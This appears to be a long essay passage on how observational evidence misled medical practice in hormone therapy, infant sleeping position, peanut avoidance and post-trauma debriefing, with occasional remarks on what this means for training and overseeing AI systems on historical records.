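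The absolute risks were small. For every 10,000 women who took the combined pill for a year, the trial's first report gave 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes, 8 more clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers, against 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The net excess was 20 events, or one for every 500 women a year. A doctor with 200 patients on the pill would see one extra coronary event about every seven years, which is far too rare to notice. Across 6 million users, the same rate would mean about 4,200 extra coronary events a year. The true figure was probably lower, because women in ordinary practice tended to start younger than the women in the trial.

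The estrogen-only trial also ended early, in 2004. Its investigators found more strokes but no clear effect on coronary disease (ratio 0.95). The ratio for breast cancer was 0.80, which suggests, if anything, a lower risk.

### Healthier women and missing heart attacks

The usual explanation for the cohorts' error is confounding, a difference between treated and untreated people that makes a treatment appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Women who took hormones to prevent disease were likely to look after themselves in other ways. They also needed a regular doctor and enough money for years of pills, and wealthier people have less heart disease whatever they take. Toh and Manson (2012), in *An Analytic Framework for Aligning Observational and Randomized Trial Data*, call the health-related part of this difference the "healthy user effect" and think it may explain some of the apparent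 benefit. An AI trained on hospital records would face the same problem.

Mittleman doubts that confounding was the main cause. A 2006 analysis of the Nurses' Health Study still found a hazard ratio of 0.68 after adjusting for smoking, weight, blood pressure, diet, exercise, education, the husband's education and many other factors. If the true ratio was the trial's 1.24, confounding alone would have to make women who chose hormones little more than half as likely (0.68 / 1.24 ≈ 0.55) to develop heart disease as nurses who matched them on all these factors. An unmeasured difference that large seems unlikely, particularly among women who shared a profession.

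The other fault was in how the researchers counted heart attacks among hormone users. Prentice explains that earlier analyses relied on reports of hormone use collected every two years. A nurse might return her questionnaire in June, start hormones in September, have a heart attack in January and stop the pills. She would report on her next questionnaire that she takes no hormones, so the analysis would count her as a non-user who had a heart attack.

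A made-up example gives a sense of how much this can matter. Suppose 10,000 women start hormones just after returning a questionnaire and 10,000 similar women never start. Among those who never start, 30 have a heart attack each year. Among the starters, 54 have one in the first year and 27 in each year after that. Over four years hormones have done net harm, with 135 heart attacks against 120. But if the researchers count the starters as non-users until the next questionnaire, the first 81 of those heart attacks go into the wrong column:

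non-users: (120 + 81) heart attacks in 60,000 woman-years = 33.5 per 10,000 a year

users: 54 heart attacks in 20,000 woman-years = 27 per 10,000 a year

27 / 33.5 ≈ 0.81

In the analysis, hormones appear to prevent a fifth of heart attacks because the women classed as users are those who got through the dangerous early period of treatment.

This counting error does most damage when a treatment's effect changes direction over time. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2015), in *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference*, point out that the same cohorts gave roughly correct answers on blood clots, breast and colon cancer, and stroke, where the risk did not reverse. The answer on stroke is doubtful. When Prentice and colleagues compared the WHI trials with a cohort the WHI had recruited alongside them, stroke ratios stayed lower in the cohort even after careful adjustment, which suggests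 that some confounding remained. Confounding and the counting error probably both distorted the cohort results, with the counting error doing more to hide the early heart attacks.

### Arranging the cohort as a trial

In 2008 a group that included several of the Nurses' Health Study's own researchers went back to its data. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, asked what trial they would have run on these nurses, and then arranged the existing records to resemble it. Epidemiologists now call this target trial emulation. It worked as follows:

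1. At a given questionnaire, the team selected nurses who would have qualified for the WHI's combined trial. These were women past the menopause who had no history of heart disease and had not taken hormones in the previous two years.
2. They divided these women into those who started combined therapy in the next two-year period and those who did not. They estimated each start date as closely as the records allowed, so that a heart attack soon after starting would count against the hormones.
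3. They followed every woman from that point and kept her in her original group even if she later stopped or started hormones. Trials use the same rule, known as intention to treat, because women who quit may differ from women who carry on.
4. Since nobody had assigned the women by chance, the team adjusted for differences in health and habits at the start.
5. They repeated the exercise at later questionnaires, up to eight times, and combined the results, with a statistical allowance for women who appeared more than once.

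The analysis used 34,575 nurses. For the first two years after starting hormones, the hazard ratio for coronary disease was 1.42. Over the whole follow-up it was 0.96. Toh and Manson later set very similar estimates from the nurses beside the trial's (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| Coronary disease, hormones against none | WHI trial | Nurses, arranged as a trial |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.55 (1.09–2.20) | 1.43 (0.92–2.23) |
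| After two years | 1.07 (0.81–1.40) | 0.91 (0.72–1.16) |
| Whole follow-up | 1.23 (0.99–1.52) | 0.99 (0.80–1.22) |
| Started under 10 years after menopause | 0.89 (0.55–1.46) | 0.88 (0.63–1.21) |
| Started 10 or more years after menopause | 1.44 (1.10–1.87) | 1.13 (0.85–1.49) |

After the re-analysis, the apparent protection was gone, and early harm appeared in data that had seemed to rule it out. The trial's ratio had been 82% higher than the cohort's (1.24 / 0.68) and was now 24% higher (1.23 / 0.99), a difference that chance could explain. Much of the remaining difference comes from women who started therapy late. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the original disagreement to differences in how long after the menopause women started therapy and how long researchers followed them.

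Mittleman presents the correction as more complete than it was. His lecture compares the old 0.68 with the new 1.42, but the second figure covers only the first two years, and its confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 2.20. The fair comparison with 0.68 is 0.96, the figure for the whole follow-up. From that figure alone, doctors would have concluded that hormones had little effect on the heart either way, which would still have been enough to stop them prescribing hormones to protect it.

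Prentice's team used a different method, which worked about as well. They could not build a sequence of trials from the WHI's own cohort because few women in it started hormones after joining. Instead, they grouped women by how long they had already been taking hormones, and the cohort's coronary results then came close to the trial's.

Both repairs came after the trial's result was known. Researchers who know the right result can keep adjusting an analysis until it matches, so a match is weaker evidence for a method than a correct prediction. Prentice praises the re-analysis but questions whether anyone would have found the early rise in heart disease without the trials. He also notes that it is hard to tell whether this kind of adjustment has succeeded without a trial to compare against. He thinks widely used preventive treatments still need randomized trials.

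Hormone therapy is a harder case for an AI's overseer than the rhythm drugs. An overseer who had read every published study in 1997 would have found a large, consistent body of evidence from patient outcomes in favour of hormones, and would have approved the prescription. No large trial had yet tested the claimed benefit in healthy women, so the overseer could have insisted on one first, as with the rhythm drugs, but that would have meant overruling most experts in the field.

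### The dispute over age and timing

The women in the WHI trials were 63 on average, and most were more than ten years past the menopause, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy*. Women usually seek treatment for hot flashes much earlier. Supporters of the "timing hypothesis" hold that estrogen slows the build-up of fatty deposits in healthy arteries but can rupture existing deposits or trigger clots. If they are right, the same pill could protect a woman of 52 and harm a woman of 68.

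Some trial evidence supports this. *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* (2008) describes a Stanford analysis of 23 randomized trials with 39,049 women. The analysis found no overall effect on coronary disease, but a 32% reduction among women under 60 and within ten years of the menopause. The WHI's combined trial suggests a similar pattern, with ratios of 0.89 for women closer to the menopause and 1.44 for those further past it.

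Grouping the same women by age removes the pattern. Toh and Manson give a ratio of 1.30 for women in their fifties and 1.21 for older women. The intervals are wide because few women in their fifties have heart attacks, and they are compatible with moderate benefit or considerable harm. The hypothesis is plausible, but the combined trial supports it only weakly.

Women who start early, the group with the best prospects for their hearts, may also have the greatest increase in breast cancer risk if they take combined therapy. When Prentice and colleagues combined the WHI's trial and cohort data, the breast cancer ratio among women who had started within five years of the menopause rose to about 2.0 after two or more years of combined therapy. For estrogen alone, it was about 1.0.

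### The correction and its correction

Doctors and patients applied the 2002 result far beyond the women and the pill that the WHI had tested. OPB reports that prescriptions fell sharply at every age, including among younger menopausal women. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on all estrogen drugs. The WHI had tested only pills of one type of estrogen, alone or with one progestin. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* notes that the WHI's results left open the safety of other formulations and delivery methods.

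Later reassurance had much less effect than the original alarm. The WHI published updated findings in 2017, but *The 2017 Women's Health Initiative study and use of hormone therapy*, an analysis of records from Taiwan, found that hormone use among middle-aged women did not change afterwards.

On 10 November 2025 the US health department announced that the FDA would start removing the boxed warnings, and blamed "more than two decades of fear and misinformation" (HHS, 2025). The FDA would remove the statements on heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia but keep the one on womb cancer for estrogen-only products, according to *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause* (Becker's Hospital Review). JoAnn Manson, who worked on both the Nurses' Health Study and the WHI, told OPB that the old warning "scares everyone away" and that removing it might turn attention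 to how the risks differ by age and health.

Critics objected to the process as well as the message. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause* that the FDA acted on the recommendation of a panel it had convened in July but did not call a formal advisory committee. Cancer doctors worried that some patients might overlook the risk. In a statement quoted by Consultant360, their US society, ASCO, responded that hormones that act on the whole body remain unsuitable for women who have had breast cancer.

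The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026 and three more on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). The warnings about heart disease and breast cancer still appear further down in the prescribing information. Demand for estrogen patches has risen, and manufacturers now make twice as many as they did a year earlier. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, warned that such broad changes could make potential harms less visible.

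Vohnoutka (2026) reports in *Is Hormone Therapy Right For Your Menopause Symptoms?* that the main US society of obstetricians and gynaecologists made hormone therapy a first choice for hot flashes and night sweats in October 2026. This was the society's first guidance on these symptoms in a dozen years, according to AsiaOne's *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (2026). The recommendation has a firm basis, since researchers on all sides accept that hormones relieve symptoms.

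US officials have gone further, claiming that women who start hormone therapy early also get less heart disease and Alzheimer's disease and are less likely to die (Pharmacy Times, *FDA Removes Black Boxed Warning From Hormone Therapies for Menopause*). That brings back part of the old case for using hormones to prevent disease, on evidence that is still disputed. ReachMD's *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Long-Term Mortality in a Danish Cohort* (2026) gives a hazard ratio for death of 0.96 among hormone users. This is reassuring about large harms, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a slightly healthier group of users could produce a 4% difference even if the drug had no effect.

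### Advice that depends on the training date

An AI that imitated American doctors of 1997 would probably have offered hormones both to a healthy woman of 65 who wanted to protect her heart and to a woman of 51 whose hot flashes kept her awake. An AI that imitated the doctors of 2004 would have correctly refused the older woman, but might well have discouraged the younger one too. An AI that imitated doctors of late 2026 would treat the younger woman with hormones and, in most cases, still refuse the older one.

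A model trained on pooled records from all these years would reproduce a mixture of practices, weighted toward whichever period supplied the most data. Adding the date to each record would let the model separate the periods, so the developer could ask it for current practice. But current practice was wrong about the first woman in 1997 and often wrong about the second in 2004.

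## Advice to parents on infant sleep and peanuts

Doctors also advise parents of healthy babies, often through books and leaflets that reach millions of families. From the mid-1950s, many recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Around 2000, they told parents of babies at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until age three. The sleeping advice probably led to tens of thousands of deaths, and the peanut advice probably caused some of the allergies it was meant to prevent. Published studies pointed to the danger of front sleeping long before doctors changed their advice, but nobody could be confident that the peanut advice was wrong until researchers ran a trial.

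### Why doctors recommended front sleeping

Doctors had a warning about front sleeping as early as 1944, when Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two thirds of infants who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at the time did not sleep that way. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) describes the short campaign against front sleeping that followed. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty. His experiment was evidence against suffocation as the cause of the deaths, but front sleeping could still have been dangerous for another reason. Gilbert and colleagues note that babies sleep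 longer on their fronts, probably because the position weakens their control of breathing and their ability to wake.

Benjamin Spock, an American paediatrician, was the best-known advocate of front sleeping. His *Baby and Child Care* had sold more than nine million copies by 1957, according to Time. Spock recommended back sleeping in his 1955 edition and front sleeping in 1956. He argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of its head by always turning the same way. He therefore thought it "preferable to accustom a baby to sleeping on his stomach from the start", as Testing Treatments' *Advice on babies’ sleeping position* quotes him. Other authors repeated these arguments or added that front sleeping reduced wind and coughing.

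Spock was right that back sleeping can flatten a baby's head. It roughly doubles the risk, according to the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), though the flattening is usually harmless. He had no good evidence that back sleeping makes choking more likely, and researchers have found none since. In one study of 111 newborns, those on their backs spat up milk but had no serious trouble breathing.

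In *Suffocated prone*, Högberg and Bergström (2000) trace the mistaken advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts to hospital routines for patients, which doctors extended to all babies. Hospitals still lay some very premature babies on their fronts for medical reasons, but nurses watch those babies constantly.

### What the published studies showed

Gilbert and colleagues read 83 books and pamphlets on infant care that were available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. One from 1943 recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts. From 1954 to 1988 a substantial share gave this advice, while others favoured the side or back, and a few warned that babies might suffocate on their fronts. None favoured the front after 1988, but the books did not consistently recommend the back until 1995.

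The team then looked for studies of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), in which an apparently healthy baby dies suddenly and investigators cannot find the cause. They found 40 studies that compared the sleeping positions of babies who died with those of healthy babies from the same community. Nearly all were case-control studies, in which researchers start from the deaths and look back at how the babies had slept. None was a randomized trial.

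Case-control studies give their results as odds ratios. In Avon, in the west of England, 93% of the babies who died of SIDS in 1987–89 usually slept on their fronts, compared with 58% of the healthy babies. The odds ratio for the front against all other positions is:

(93 / 7) ÷ (58 / 42) ≈ 9.6

Because SIDS is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so infants in Avon who slept on their fronts were nearly ten times as likely to die of it.

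Gilbert and colleagues pooled the studies cumulatively in order of publication, as Antman and colleagues had done for heart attack treatments. The two studies available by 1970, from London and Northern Ireland, gave a combined odds ratio for sudden infant death of 2.93 for sleeping on the front compared with the back (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Books continued to recommend putting babies to sleep on their fronts for another 18 years.

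The 1970 date is slightly too early for somebody relying on published papers. The London researchers reported in 1965 that babies who died were less likely to have been on their backs, but they didn't publish their figures for each position until 1972. Those figures appeared as a graph, so Gilbert and colleagues had to ask for the exact numbers. The two studies included only about 60 front sleepers between them, and the Northern Irish researcher doubted his own result, which was statistically significant for the position in which babies usually slept but not for the position in which the dead babies were found. A reader who compared the front with all other positions combined would not have had a significant result until 1986.

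In 1972, the evidence that front sleeping tripled the risk of death came from two small studies and was inconclusive. It was still reason enough to stop recommending front sleeping and collect more data, because nobody had shown that the position prevented choking. Researchers published no new comparisons until 1986, even though several teams had collected the data. One American team may have discouraged the others. It found that 85% of babies who died of SIDS were on their fronts, but claimed, without giving data on healthy babies, that this was normal for the area.

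The advice also made front sleeping look safer than it was. As with hormones, the people who followed it tended to be at lower risk already, which hid part of the harm. After the advice changed, the bias reversed. The pooled odds ratio for front sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the change and 6.91 in later ones. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect, and add that parents may have misreported the sleeping position once they knew it was dangerous. An overseer who checks standard advice against ordinary health records may therefore judge it safer than it is.

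### Deaths before and after the campaigns

According to AIMS's *The Politics of Cot Death*, Dutch paediatricians began recommending that babies sleep on their fronts after hearing a talk at a 1971 congress in Vienna, and mothers stopped putting babies to sleep on their backs, as they traditionally had. The cot death rate had tripled by 1986. The Netherlands began the first "back to sleep" campaign in 1987, and the rate fell by 40%.

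Britain began its national campaign in 1991. The Lullaby Trust reports that SIDS killed 2 in every 1,000 British babies in 1989 and now kills about 0.3 in every 1,000. Gilbert and colleagues found that SIDS fell by 50–70% in many countries. The new advice still contained an error. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US society of children's doctors, accepted side sleeping as an alternative until 1996. Later research found that side sleeping carried a 36% higher risk than back sleeping.

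Some of the fall in SIDS had other causes. Fama, in *Post #3 Back-to-Sleep series*, points out that American officials increasingly recorded such deaths as accidental suffocation or "unknown cause", and that infant deaths in general were falling. The US SIDS rate fell 71%, from 130 per 100,000 births in 1990 to 38 in 2020. Counting all sudden unexpected infant deaths together removes most of the effect of relabelling. *Characteristics of Sudden Unexpected Infant Deaths* (Erck Lambert, Parks and colleagues, 2026) reports that this broader rate fell 39%, from 154.6 per 100,000 in 1990 to 93.9 in 1999. It has hardly improved since. But a general improvement in infant health would not explain why Dutch deaths tripled and then fell, or why deaths fell in different countries soon after each changed its advice.

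To estimate the deaths caused by the advice in England and Wales, Gilbert and colleagues assumed that the SIDS rate after the first month of life would otherwise have stayed at 0.6 per 1,000 births, its level in the year after the British campaign. For each year from 1974 to 1991, they calculated:

excess deaths = (that year's rate − 0.6) × births / 1,000

The total was about 11,000 babies, or nearly 12 a week. The estimate for the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia was at least 50,000.

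They call the British calculation crude. It counts every death above the later rate as caused by the advice, including any that better health care would have prevented anyway. But it omits deaths before 1974, when doctors did not yet routinely record SIDS as a cause. If other improvements accounted for half the excess, the advice would still have caused about 5,500 infant deaths in England and Wales.

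### Keeping peanuts from babies

In 1998 the UK health department advised that babies with a family history of allergic conditions should avoid peanuts until they were three, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that high-risk babies should start cow's milk at one year, eggs at two, and peanuts, other nuts and fish at three. Both bodies hoped that delaying these foods would make babies less likely to become allergic to them.

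A paediatric nutrition handbook from Skyscape describes part of the evidence for the American schedule. In some studies, babies who drank hypoallergenic formula and started allergenic foods late had less eczema than babies on unrestricted diets. These studies were poor evidence about peanuts because eczema is a different outcome from peanut allergy and the babies' diets differed in more than one way.

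The Academy reviewed the research again and concluded in January 2008 that there was no good evidence for delaying solid foods beyond six months, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Parents get reprieve on children’s allergies* reported. But it did not formally recommend when babies should start eating peanuts, according to later guidance from AAAAI, the main US society of allergy specialists. Britain withdrew its advice in 2009.

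### Jewish children in two countries

Du Toit, Katz and colleagues (2008), in *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence*, compared 5,171 Jewish schoolchildren in Britain with 5,615 in Israel. The two groups had similar genetic backgrounds but very different diets as babies. Questionnaires showed that 1.85% of the British children and 0.17% of the Israeli children were allergic to peanuts. Nutrition Insight reports that 69% of Israeli babies were eating peanuts at nine months, compared with 10% of British babies.

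The researchers took the figures on infant diet from a separate survey of mothers with babies aged 4 to 24 months. They could therefore show that the country where babies ate more peanuts had less allergy, but not that the children who ate peanuts were the ones who did not develop it. Israel and Britain also differ in many other ways. A trial was already under way. Du Toit and colleagues wrote that "current recommendations should remain unchanged" until trials had produced results (quoted in FoodNavigator's *Early peanut exposure may reduce chances of allergy*, 2008).

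### The LEAP trial

The Learning Early About Peanut Allergy trial (LEAP) enrolled 640 British infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. The investigators first pricked each baby's skin with peanut extract and excluded 76 who reacted strongly, because they were probably allergic already. They randomly assigned the rest either to avoid peanuts until the age of five or to eat them at least three times a week, for a weekly total of 6 grams of peanut protein, or about three teaspoons of peanut butter. At five, the children ate peanut under test conditions to show whether they were allergic. The *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* gives the overall result, and *Dietary Intervention during Weaning and Development of Food Allergy* gives the results by skin test:

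| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five, avoided peanuts | Allergic at five, ate peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All infants | 17.2% | 3.2% |

The overall difference is 14 percentage points, so eating peanuts prevented about one allergy for every seven babies who ate them (1 / 0.14 ≈ 7). The benefit was largest among babies who had already begun to react, whom a cautious doctor would have been most likely to keep away from peanuts. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* reports that in a follow-up study, the protection lasted through a year without peanuts. The trial did not test babies at ordinary risk or those who reacted strongly at the start.

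LEAP found an 81% lower rate of allergy among peanut eaters, not far from the 91% difference between Israel and Britain. The observational evidence was right this time, but in 2008 nobody could reliably distinguish it from the observational studies of hormones, which had also looked convincing.

### Allergies since the guidelines changed

Medical societies endorsed giving peanut to high-risk infants early in life in 2015, soon after the trial results came out. In 2017, guidelines from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recommended giving babies suitable peanut foods early, according to the Allergy & Asthma Network's *Early Introduction of Allergens Linked to Drop in Food Allergies*.

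Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy*, then looked for an effect in ordinary practice. According to Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025), they used the records of about 125,000 children at nearly 50 US clinics and identified allergies from diagnosis codes and prescriptions for adrenaline injectors. Among children who entered the study in 2012–14, 0.79% were diagnosed with peanut allergy by age three. The figure was 0.53% for those who entered in 2015–17, after the first guidelines, and 0.45% for those in 2017–19. The total fall is 43%, or about one fewer diagnosis for every 300 children.

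Comparing children before and after a change in advice cannot show that the advice caused the difference, and the researchers did not know what the babies had eaten. According to a commentary quoted by HCPLive (2025), the clinics may not represent the whole country, and studies that confirm allergies with food tests are needed. Diagnoses of other food allergies in children without peanut allergy also fell, from 0.67% to 0.48%. Parents may have also started giving babies other allergenic foods early, or doctors may have become slower to diagnose allergies. Given LEAP's result, the new advice probably caused much of the fall in peanut allergy, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

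### Reading the evidence and creating it

An overseer who had pooled the published sleep studies in the early 1970s could have stopped approving advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Recommending that they sleep on their backs would have carried little risk, since babies had commonly slept that way before. An equally careful overseer in 2000 could have seen that the advice to withhold peanuts had little support, as the Academy did in 2008, but could not have known that babies should eat them instead. Advising parents to feed babies peanuts might have harmed those who were already allergic, so it needed a trial first. The LEAP investigators began giving babies peanuts while official British advice was still to withhold them. An AI that followed the official advice would have withheld peanuts from every high-risk baby, and nobody could have learned from its records that this was a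 mistake.

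## Counselling after trauma and mentoring of boys at risk

Parents who followed the advice on sleep and peanuts could not tell whether it had worked, but people who receive counselling usually have an opinion. Counsellors tend to take a good opinion as a sign of success, as do developers who train chatbots on user ratings. For two practices, researchers have both the clients' opinions and randomized trials. Many survivors of accidents and disasters approved of psychological debriefing, a single session of guided talk soon after the event, but it did not prevent lasting distress. Men who had spent part of their boyhood in a Massachusetts mentoring programme remembered it as helpful, but they turned out no better than similar boys who were not in it, and worse on several measures.

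### A single session soon after the event

Mitchell, who later helped set up an American foundation to promote the method, first described it in 1983 for ambulance crews. Other practitioners adapted it for victims and their relatives. Bisson (2000), in *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*, sets out a widely used version by Dyregrov, which has seven stages:

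1. The debriefer explains the purpose and the rules, including that nobody has to speak.
2. The survivor describes in detail what happened.
3. The survivor recalls what they thought, saw, heard and smelled at the time.
4. The debriefer draws out feelings such as fear, guilt and anger. This is usually the longest stage.
5. The debriefer stresses that these reactions are normal and describes symptoms that may follow.
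6. They discuss how to cope and which friends or relatives could help.
7. The debriefer explains when to seek further treatment, often with a leaflet.

The main aim was to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person keeps reliving the event, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. In theory, a frightening memory becomes less distressing as the person faces it and talks about it, while avoidance keeps it distressing. Early emotional release should therefore stop bad mental habits from forming. Bisson traces part of this idea to the psychologist Rachman, who in 1980 listed what helps and hinders people in absorbing a disturbing experience. The helpful factors included talking and calm rehearsal, but the hindrances included exposure that was uncontrolled or too brief, which could describe a single session on a hospital ward.

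Debriefing spread quickly in the 1980s and early 1990s. It entered standard emergency plans, and some services in Scandinavia used it routinely. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* reports that debriefers offered it to anyone who had been through a traumatic event, without first checking for symptoms. Bisson, a psychiatrist who learned of the method in the British Army and then used it, thinks it became popular more because of a social wish to help than because of theory or evidence. When he and a colleague reviewed the research in 1994, they found no randomized trial that supported it.

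### Trials with burn and accident patients

Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, randomly assigned 133 adults to a debriefing, alone or with a partner, or to no debriefing. The sessions took place about six days after the burn and lasted 45 minutes on average. An interviewer who did not know which patients had received one saw 110 of them three and thirteen months after the burn. At thirteen months, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. (Bisson's thesis analyses a slightly different set of patients and gives 26% and 11%, a gap that chance could explain.)

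In Oxford, Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues (1996), in *A randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing*, tested a one-hour session with 106 people in hospital after road accidents, mostly within two days of the crash. Two other British teams ran trials with victims of violent crime and with women who had miscarried. All four trials used the Impact of Event Scale, a questionnaire about unwanted memories and avoidance that runs from 0 to 75, with higher scores for worse symptoms. Bisson reports these average scores at the start and at follow-up:

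| Trial | Follow-up | Debriefed | Not debriefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns | 13 months | 16.3 → 19.5 | 15.4 → 9.6 |
| Road accidents | 4 months | 15.1 → 16.0 | 15.3 → 12.9 |
| Violent crime | 11 months | 28.5 → 15.9 | 28.0 → 15.9 |
| Miscarriage | 4 months | 40.8 → 26.7 | 41.8 → 29.5 |

Debriefing gave no clear benefit in any of the four trials. It is less certain whether it did harm, because in both trials where the debriefed patients fared worse, they had started out with more severe injuries. The debriefed burn patients had burns over an average of 6.3% of their skin, against 4.2% for the others, and far more of them had been in accidents that injured other people too. The person recruiting patients also held the list of random assignments, which may have let some of the more distressed patients end up in the debriefing group. After Bisson adjusted for burn size and initial depression,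 debriefing no longer predicted symptoms. He concludes that it most likely had no effect.

The Oxford researchers reached a harsher verdict after three years. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, traced 61 of the 106 patients and found no significant overall difference between the two groups on the Impact of Event Scale. But among patients who had scored 24 or more at the start, those who were debriefed still had symptoms while the others had recovered, though this comparison involves only about 17 people. The debriefed group also reported more psychiatric symptoms in general, more pain, worse physical recovery and more money problems.

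An hour of talk seems unlikely to cause pain three years later. The debriefed patients' worse arm and leg injuries are a more obvious explanation. The difference in pain remained after Mayou and colleagues adjusted for injury severity, but a severity score cannot capture everything about an injury. The physical results make it harder to trust that the two groups were alike in other respects.

*Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* reports a trial that tested emotional release directly, and it gives better evidence of harm to the most distressed people. Researchers randomly assigned 236 adults to a debriefing that encouraged them to express their feelings, one that gave them information, or no debriefing. All three groups improved by about the same amount. But among people who were highly agitated at the start, those in the emotional debriefing had more PTSD symptoms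 at six weeks than those with no debriefing. Subgroup results are often flukes, though here two separate trials point the same way.

Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, reviewed 15 trials for Cochrane. Most were of poor quality. Single debriefing sessions with individuals did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress, and 6 to 13 months after the event debriefed people's symptoms were slightly worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.50). The reviewers concluded that "compulsory debriefing of victims of trauma should cease".

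Researchers can only guess at how debriefing might do harm. Mayou and colleagues suggest that it may lead patients to brood on the accident instead of putting it behind them. According to *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, going back over the event may interfere with a recovery that would have happened by itself.

### Recovery without treatment

Most people recover from a traumatic event without treatment. In one American study that Bisson describes, 65% of assault victims had the symptoms of PTSD after a week, 37% after a month and 15% after three months. Many people dropped out, so the later figures are rough. Anyone who debriefed those victims in the first week and met them again at three months would have seen most of them get better.

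The violent-crime trial shows how misleading this can be. The average score fell by 44% among debriefed victims and by 43% among victims whom the researchers only assessed. A debriefer's own records would include only the first group, so debriefing would look very successful. Bisson warns that, without a controlled trial, natural recovery gives debriefers a "spurious sense" that they have prevented PTSD.

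Clients cannot make the comparison either, because they do not know how they would have felt without the session. In the burn trial, 16 of the roughly 31 patients who answered the question called their debriefing "definitely useful", but they had recovered no better than the rest. The women who had miscarried rated the helpfulness of theirs at 74 out of 100 on average. After an earthquake in Australia, 80% of the emergency and relief workers who were debriefed found the debriefing helpful, but researchers detected no benefit over two years.

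The good ratings had some basis. In the miscarriage trial, 71% of the debriefed women felt they'd had an opportunity to talk about their feelings, compared with 29% of the others, and being listened to in hospital has some value in itself. Bisson accepts that the questionnaires may be too crude to pick up subtle benefits, but he thinks it more likely that satisfaction is a poor guide to later symptoms.

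Even the details of debriefers' records could mislead, for example by making long sessions look harmful. In the burn trial, patients who had longer sessions had worse symptoms a year later (a correlation of 0.49), but session length was almost as strongly correlated with how distressed they were beforehand. Bisson's explanation is that people with few symptoms had little to discuss.

A developer who trained an AI to imitate debriefers in the early 1990s would have had plenty of records of clients who talked, felt grateful and recovered. The records would not have included the people who recovered just as well without a debriefing. Patients would have lost little if counsellors had withheld debriefing until somebody ran a controlled trial.

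### Emergency crews and current guidelines

Defenders of debriefing reply that the trials tested the wrong thing. Mitchell designed his method for crews who had faced the same incident together, and he and a colleague later argued that it should be used only as part of a wider programme of support. Dyregrov holds that the group is essential because members hear that others reacted as they did. He also holds that practitioners should not use the technique with individuals. The Oxford patients were injured and unprepared, and each had one hour with a researcher instead of a structured group session of two or three hours. Mayou and colleagues accept that their results do not extend to group debriefing.

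This is a fair objection to using the hospital trials as proof that group debriefing harms emergency crews, but it isn't evidence that group debriefing works. After a hotel fire in Norway, 38 of 39 debriefed firefighters called the session useful, but their symptoms were no different from those of firefighters who had only talked with colleagues. After a plane crash in Amsterdam, 24% of debriefed police officers had partial PTSD at 18 months, compared with 17% of those who weren't debriefed. Neither study was randomized.

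*A randomised controlled trial of group debriefing* avoided that problem but was less realistic. The researchers showed 64 students a distressing video of paramedics at a road accident, then debriefed half of them and gave the other half tea, biscuits and time to chat. A month later the two groups were equally well. A video is milder than a real disaster, so there may have been little distress left to prevent.

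*Revisiting the debriefing debate* pooled studies of people who had experienced trauma at work, the setting defenders of debriefing care about most. It excluded studies without a proper comparison group; their very large apparent benefits probably came partly from natural recovery. Of the controlled studies, four found a significant benefit and one found significant harm, but the combined results gave no consistent evidence that debriefing prevents or reduces PTSD symptoms. The case against group debriefing for crews is therefore weaker than the case against single sessions for injured patients, and group debriefing may still have a modest benefit.

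Most treatment guidelines now advise against routine single-session debriefing for adults. They changed after the first version of the Cochrane review appeared in 1997, some fourteen years after Mitchell first described the method. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* lists it as having no research support and as potentially harmful. The Cochrane reviewers suggest watching for people who develop symptoms and treating them. That approach has some support. In a trial that Bisson cites, five sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on a patient's thoughts and habits, prevented PTSD in people with severe early symptoms, while supportive counselling did not.

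### Friendly guidance for boys in Massachusetts

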